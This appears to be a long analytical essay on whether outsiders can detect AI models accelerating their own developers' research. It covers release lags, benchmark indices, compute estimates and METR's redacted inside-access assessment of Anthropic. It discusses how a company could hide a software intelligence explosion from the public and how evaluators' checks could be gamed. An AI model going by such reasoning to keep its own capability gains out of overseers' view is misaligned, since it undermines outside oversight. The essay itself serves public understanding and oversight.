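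The world therefore learned of the achievement within days, much less time than any company in the table took to release a model. Outsiders could also check the proof without access to Claude, because Alpöge shared millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library soon confirmed that it was correct.

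Outsiders could learn less from the proof about the model used to produce it. Mills reported that Alpöge used an unreleased version, but the passages of the letter that Mowshowitz quotes credit only "Claude". Someone who read only those passages could not have known whether the model was already on sale. The same uncertainty arose in September with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Harrison Dupré attributes that solution only to "an advanced AI model".

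Nobody can work out from a theorem how many months of progress it represents, either. Alpöge steered the early work, and the result also depended on how long Claude ran and on ideas that others had published in October. A public model given the same guidance might have got some of the way. The proof shows that the capability existed by mid-November, but not when it first appeared or how far it exceeded that of the products then available.

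The announcement surprised forecasters. Just before it, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved around 2035, and as recently as July the forecast had been the 2040s. Claude gave a 0.05% probability that it would be resolved within a 40-day window. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Some of the surprise came from inattention rather than secrecy. OpenAI had announced the Navier–Stokes result two months earlier, but many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date.

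People may have overcorrected once the news was out. Within a week, the odds on a prediction market rose from 5% to more than 50% that before 2028 someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Mowshowitz thinks the odds should have risen, but not that far.

Unreleased models also become known by accident, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2025, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of the internal language models at Elon Musk's company xAI, according to AI Frontiers. Many may have been minor variants, but few outsiders could have guessed how many there were.

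Using AI to improve AI matters most for an intelligence explosion, but it leaves the least public evidence. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and the mathematician's employer both want to publish the proof, whereas a company whose model finds a way to train its successor with half the computing power can use the method without telling anyone. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that methods good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. If he is right, feats in mathematics are an indirect warning about AI research. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because a computer can check a proof conclusively, while a promising training method may need an expensive experiment to test.

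### What a fixed lag hides when progress speeds up

The effect of acceleration on the gap is easiest to see with a constant speed-up. Let L be the release lag in months and s the speed-up, which is the current rate of progress divided by the old rate. During the lag, the company makes s months of old-pace progress in every month, so the public is behind by

hidden progress = s × L.

If public models lag unreleased ones by three months, the public misses three months of progress at the old pace. The same lag hides six months' worth of such progress if the pace doubles, and 30 months' worth if it rises tenfold. Patel warned about this widening gap.

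In a real intelligence explosion, the speed-up would itself keep rising. One simple way to describe this is to let the speed-up at month t be e^(t/τ), where e is about 2.718 and τ (tau) is the number of months in which the speed-up grows by that factor. To get the hidden progress, one adds up everything the company has achieved between month t − L, the date of the newest public model, and month t:

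hidden progress = τ(e^(t/τ) − e^((t−L)/τ)).

If τ is six months (so the speed-up doubles about every four months) and the lag stays at three months, the formula gives the following figures.

| Month | Speed-up inside the company | Speed-up visible in public models | Hidden progress, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
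| 18 | 20.1 | 12.2 | 47.4 |

The first row is slightly below three months because the formula assumes the pace was already rising before month 0. The public is nearly a year and a half behind by month 12 and almost four years behind by month 18. Multiplying the speed-up at month 12 by the three-month lag would give 22 months, which is too high because the company was moving more slowly at the start of those three months.

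The third column shows that at month 12, public models are improving at 4.5 times the old pace, which anyone who follows them closely would notice. With a fixed lag, outsiders still see the explosion, but they see it three months late and underestimate it, in this example always by a factor of about 1.6. If it took a doubling of the public pace to convince outsiders that something unusual was happening, they would be convinced shortly after month 7, when the pace inside the company was already 3.3 times the old one.

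A faster explosion makes the underestimate worse. If τ were a month and a half and the lag stayed the same, the pace inside the company would be more than seven times what the public could see. By the time outsiders noticed that the pace had doubled, the company would be moving almost fifteen times as fast as before.

All this assumes that the company releases improvements continuously. In practice it releases a model every few months, and the public falls further behind between releases. If progress were a constant ten times faster than normal, and the company released a three-month-old model every three months, the public would be behind by between 30 and 60 months of progress at the normal pace. Outsiders would also have to wait months longer to be confident that the acceleration was lasting, because they would need two or three releases to distinguish it from one good model.

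Buck and Anders expect competition to shrink the lag for a while, but think it could perhaps grow again near an intelligence explosion if one company pulls clearly ahead. They also expect gossip to dwindle. If progress were ten times faster, each month added to the lag would hide another ten months of progress at the old pace, so a slightly longer safety review could keep more from the public than GPT-4's entire delay did.

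That arithmetic complicates the case for delaying releases. AI Frontiers says the time between internal use and release could be an "adaptation buffer". Security firms, for example, could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get it. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against holding models back unless AI is also slowed down. Brinton goes further and would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research.

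Brinton's rule would remove most of the gap that matters here, but a company that built a model dangerously good at hacking would have to either release it to everyone or keep it out of its own research. Security firms would then lose the head start proposed for them in AI Frontiers, unless the company could give them the model first. A three-month buffer looks like a sensible compromise at the current pace of progress, but it would be harder to defend if progress sped up so much that the buffer held back 30 months' worth.

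### When the explosion is shorter than the lag

If an intelligence explosion were shorter than the release lag, the public would see none of it while it was happening. Suppose a company releases its models six months after it first uses them, and its research runs at ten times the old pace for four months before hitting some limit. The company makes 40 months of progress in that time, while the public gets models from before the explosion, which improve at the usual rate. The first model to benefit from the explosion comes out six months after the explosion starts and two months after it ends.

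In the extreme case, people outside the company would have no chance to respond until it had already decided what to do with its new systems, even if it kept every promise about release dates. Buck and Anders worry about a milder version of this, in which the public can have its say only after decisions about safety and governance have become irreversible.

The better-supported estimates point to a slower acceleration. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a tenfold speed-up would take a year and a half, which is longer than any completed lag in the table and six times a lag of three months. If the pace rose exponentially over that time, public models released three months late would be improving almost seven times as fast as before by the end. Outsiders would be behind by about two years of progress at the old pace, but they would very likely notice that progress had sped up.

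If the company hid an explosion of that length by selling weaker models that improved only at the old pace, its unreleased models would end up ahead of its products by more than four years of progress at that pace.

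## How accurately can outsiders estimate the frontier?

Outsiders can compare released models to within a few months of progress. They are much worse at estimating how much computing power went into a model, and they can't measure an unreleased model unless its developer publishes information about it. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some internal figures, so anyone can now check some outside estimates against them.

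### Test scores

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that each score follows

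score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores at once, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

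The curve also shows why progress is hard to see on an easy benchmark. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. Raising α(C − D) from 0 to 2 lifts the score to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 lifts the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

METR's time horizon has the same weakness. It measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic reported was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November review of public models for METR, reported that measuring such abilities was becoming harder.

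Even the best index is imprecise. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a score of 161.7, with a confidence interval of 159.0 to 164.9. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval covers five months of progress, about as much as the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon a speed-up would be detectable in an index. They simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast, then looked for a bend in the resulting scores. With a realistic amount of noise, their method detected the bend within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. If one period in ten contained a real speed-up and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine.

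On real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times faster in about April 2024, just short of the doubling that would have counted as an alarm. Outsiders became more confident about two years later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

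An index can only include models that someone has tested. If a company doubled its pace in January and released its models three months late, the first effects would appear in April, and an index might show them in June or July.

### Training compute

Outsiders also try to work out a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice (the utilisation) and the length of the run. Take a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

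100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

The number of chips is often the easiest figure to find, from company announcements or from satellite images and power data. The other figures are usually guesses, and modest changes to them can change the estimate a lot.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the cluster used | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
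| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training compute | 0.8 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |

The high estimate is almost seven times the low one, though none of the assumptions is extreme. An outsider who doesn't know whether the training run used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers could be off by another factor of two, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

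Outsiders can use a simpler method if the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses at each step) for each token (a fragment of text). The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

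Without such disclosures, outsiders can look to a model's price and speed for clues to its size. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Slow responses also suggest a large model, because the chips have to read its active parameters from memory for every step of the answer. Both clues are weak, since a company may charge more because customers will pay more, and better chips can make a large model fast.

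In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

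Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his own figures in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks most of them probably used fewer than 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high. To fit the lower total, he reduced utilisation from 60–70% to about 40%, cut active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, halved the training data per parameter, and assumed 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. His hardware estimate fell by only half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because each 16-bit operation takes longer. The new figures are consistent with Kaplan's statement, but other combinations would be too.

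Kaplan gave a ceiling for most of the models, but not all, so Anthropic may have used more than that for the largest. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable could have exceeded 10^26.

### What compute says about capability

A correct compute estimate would still leave outsiders unsure how capable the model was, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues measured this improvement with the equation

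C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta used the same algorithms and data, so the differences in capability should come from compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

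The rate of improvement is very uncertain, since the three Llama families together are consistent with anything from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. The same tenfold drop would take seven months at the fastest rate and would never happen at the slowest.

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues' central estimate supports this, but less strongly. They found that frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on their index, and that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. The plausible range for algorithms was 0.1 to 0.5, so their data are consistent with either a small contribution or a dominant one. Kaplan has seen newer data, including the training records of Anthropic's own models.

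All this makes the size of a training run a poor warning sign. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cautioned that rules based on the scale of pretraining might stop working as companies turned to other ways of improving models. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limit on its internal pace might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations for one model, as AI makes research more productive. An outsider could estimate the compute for every run correctly and still miss a software explosion.

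A company's total computing power remains more informative. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out the later stages of training. A small project may also benefit less from new algorithms than the yearly averages suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues had too little data to account for this.

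### Revenue, chip prices and job adverts

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up even if each company's growth rate had stayed constant.

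Later figures weaken the case for using revenue as a signal. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, by Todd's account. In the third quarter it grew by 45%, a rate of a little over fourfold a year. Yet Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dates the drastic acceleration in AI to around that summer, so an outsider relying on revenue would have concluded that the company was slowing down when he saw research speeding up.

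Chip rents might also rise if AI labour became very valuable. Todd estimates that a true human-level AI worker could push the rent of an H100 from about $2 an hour towards $50. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. He could not tell whether the increase was the start of a trend or a temporary effect of popular coding products. A company running an intelligence explosion on chips it already had might not affect the rental market much.

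Job adverts are a weaker clue. They can show that a company is starting work in a new area, such as chip design, but they reveal little about how well the work is going. If AI took over research, the company might advertise fewer research jobs, but it would also do that if it ran short of money.

### Extrapolating the trend

Outsiders who lack current data often extend an old trend. In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* used this method to predict models' ratings in a public contest from their release dates, then predicted benchmark scores from those ratings. Any error in the predicted ratings would therefore carry over into the predicted scores.

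Simple extrapolation can estimate the frontier reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn through the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They deliberately chose an unfavourable cutoff, just before reasoning models arrived.

Forecasts that used test results to predict how AI would perform in real research have missed by far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

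These ratios exaggerate the forecasting error because real research is messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic marking. A model can improve at the test as fast as forecast and still struggle with real research. But anyone who relied on the extrapolations would have thought a company much closer to automating its research than it was.

### Surprises in both directions

Buck cites DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, as a model whose quality surprised even insiders at rival companies. He gives no record of what people had predicted, but the surprise is consistent with a weakness of judging models by compute. DeepSeek trained the model with about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, so an observer who assumed that a strong model needed a huge training run would have underrated it.

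Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic was exaggerating Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and treated finding software weaknesses separately from exploiting weaknesses already found.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some outsiders had thought the two models were about equal because several tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The difference became clear once testers had the April version and harder benchmarks.

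The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model did better than those tools. Epoch AI concluded that its practical advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

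The size of the jump also depended on the index. On Anthropic's own index, Todd reports, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months. Outsiders converted the result to Epoch's general index and got about 161, which was on trend. When Anthropic released Fable, a public model of the same class, Epoch AI scored it at 162.5, almost exactly the score expected if the best model in March had been followed by growth of 14 points a year. The outsiders' conversion was close, but it gave little hint of the leap in hacking ability.

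### A trend outsiders couldn't see

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss had been falling seven times as fast since about February as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so no outsider could have reproduced the trend. The faster decline had been under way for about nine months before the public saw it.

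Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that capability indices showed no comparable acceleration. The indices may still be right, because loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

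Outsiders may have known more about the causes than about the trend. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the bend. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed an old problem and then quickly used computing power it already had, which would be a one-off catch-up by human researchers rather than the start of an explosion. The explanation is plausible, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it. But it came after the data, and knowing about Spud in March had not let outsiders estimate how steep the bend was.

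The figures Kaplan published in reply also provide a measure of the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anthropic's public models had gained 9.5 points in the five months since the first Fable, so the internal model was three and a half months ahead at that pace. Earlier evidence had suggested a lead of two to five months, so outsiders had its size about right, but they couldn't tell how much of it came from AI doing the research. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show this and that finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

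## What did evaluators see with access inside a company?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study unpublished data and question staff about how much AI was speeding up their research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. Most of the evidence METR found most informative is still secret because Anthropic used its right to redact it.

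In an inside-access assessment like this one, a developer gives outside evaluators access to its unpublished data, models or staff. The assessment can expose a hidden intelligence explosion only if the developer gives them access to evidence of it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied how fast Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR calls the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning,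 its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

Still, Anthropic decided what METR saw. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks on them. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

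Company records and interviews can show how fast known internal models are improving. They are much less likely to uncover doctored figures or a model that leadership hides from most staff. METR said that the methods used in an earlier review of Anthropic would not withstand a developer trying to game them. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to do this in 2026, but a company determined to hide an intelligence explosion would try.

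### Measuring the speed-up

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's capability index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method is to plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines, in this case one up to October 2025 and one from then on. If the first line rises by b₁ points a year and the second by b₂, then

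speed-up = b₂ / b₁.

METR found that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so a year at the new pace brought nearly as much progress as two years at the old one. A company would have the same speed-up if its models gained 14 points a year before that date and 26.6 points a year afterwards.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
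| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result. As Brinsa explains, it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR got the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, there would be hardly any speed-up to hide. The assumption matters because solving a few more of the hardest tasks is a big advance if those tasks are spread far apart in difficulty, but a small one if they are bunched together.

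METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also says the true acceleration could be smaller if the earlier period was unusually slow. But most of the baseline period falls after September 2024, when the first reasoning models had already sped up progress across the field, so a doubling since October 2025 would come on top of that speedup.

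Most of the team settled on a figure of about two after weighing the index together with evidence that Anthropic later redacted. This conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work. AP (2026) described the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

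### What the unreleased models changed

On METR's chart, the later internal models continue the steeper line of progress. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading but considers it valid if the internal models are left out.

A few extra models can help outsiders distinguish a one-time jump in progress from a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 14 points a year, and it then builds one exceptional model worth an additional 6 points before returning to its old pace. Six months after the old trend ends, it has gained 13 points. If its pace had instead risen permanently to 1.9 times the old one, it would have gained 13.3 points, and nobody could tell the difference. After a full year, the totals would be 20 and 26.6. Outsiders therefore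 need models from the second half of the year, which are the ones a company is most likely to still be keeping to itself.

The unreleased models changed the estimated size of the speed-up much less. Mowshowitz says that adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had published the lower figure in the documentation for one of its Haiku models. Outsiders who trusted that figure were therefore close on the size of the speed-up, but they lacked good evidence that it would last, which matters more for judging whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

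### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In late 2025, by contrast, factors other than AI probably played a large part. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

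Another researcher said that setting up a test of a single idea once took up to two days, so researchers left some experiments undone, but that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". As Lorica notes, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it ruled out.

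In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain also seems hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast, though the two figures measure different things and may be compatible.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the unredacted report, shows why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, because their contribution would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 while compute's stayed at 0.5. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of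 the growth, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance does not give them more of it. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × compute).

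If compute doesn't change, labour has to grow by the square of the increase in output, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the increase in labour at perhaps ten times by now, which is close to what the staff reported.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, the four- to ninefold gain would shrink to roughly three- to fivefold. Cotra stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower than ten. Still, the calculation shows how a company's research could change enormously while outsiders saw its models improve only somewhat faster than before.

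### What people had expected

Many well-informed outsiders expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. An earlier post on Redwood Research's blog, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast. Kwa (2026), also of METR, took a middle position in July. Anthropic had said that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the code was as good as before and no wordier, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, but others at METR disagreed.

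Greenblatt's forecast may not have been very wrong. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.3 times what it was before, which is the top of his range. But if METR's central judgment is right, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times, well above his range.

Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that so many people were surprised. About six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had been warning loudly for months. On this view, outsiders had the information but did not believe it. That is partly right, but a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to talk up its progress, and outsiders had no independent evidence to check its claims against until METR supplied some.

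### The public and private versions of one report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its models, and evaluators can read a fuller version than the public one. In the public version of the August 2026 report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

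The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie. But it left out how close the estimate was to a twofold speedup and how unsure the company was. These omissions matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twofold. According to Cotra's summary of the July version, the company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

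In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra interprets the evidence to mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company was more cautious in its stock market prospectus that same week, saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anyone following only Anthropic's own statements would have thought in November that the company was approaching a threshold that METR thought it might have crossed by July.

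METR published the review 113 days after 15 July. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace would make progress that used to take more than seven months.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR objected to the sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it, which is close to what METR found in the autumn. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

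The public could have spotted only some of these weaknesses. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report drew substantially on unpublished material, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material during other work with the company. In both reviews, inside access helped METR correct the public account. The corrections left Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk in place but showed weaknesses in its reasoning in February and its wording in August.

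### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR was allowed to say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

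Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the same details would also help outsiders work out whether an intelligence explosion was under way. METR says much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to put it together. Publishing the evidence would therefore not have settled the debate, but it would have allowed more people to take part.

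In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report, adding, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

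Cotra had warned about this kind of arrangement in September, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, because the science is young and has no settled methods. A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts in one sentence because other people know what the auditor checked. Nobody has agreed on how to check whether AI is speeding up AI research, so an evaluator's verdict means less unless the evaluator shows how they reached it.

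### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. SE Gyges wrote it in September, after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

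METR's financial ties to AI companies are less direct. It refuses cash from them but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR also grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR later received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

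Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Whether the law should give AI evaluators similar protection from dismissal is part of the question of what developers must disclose.

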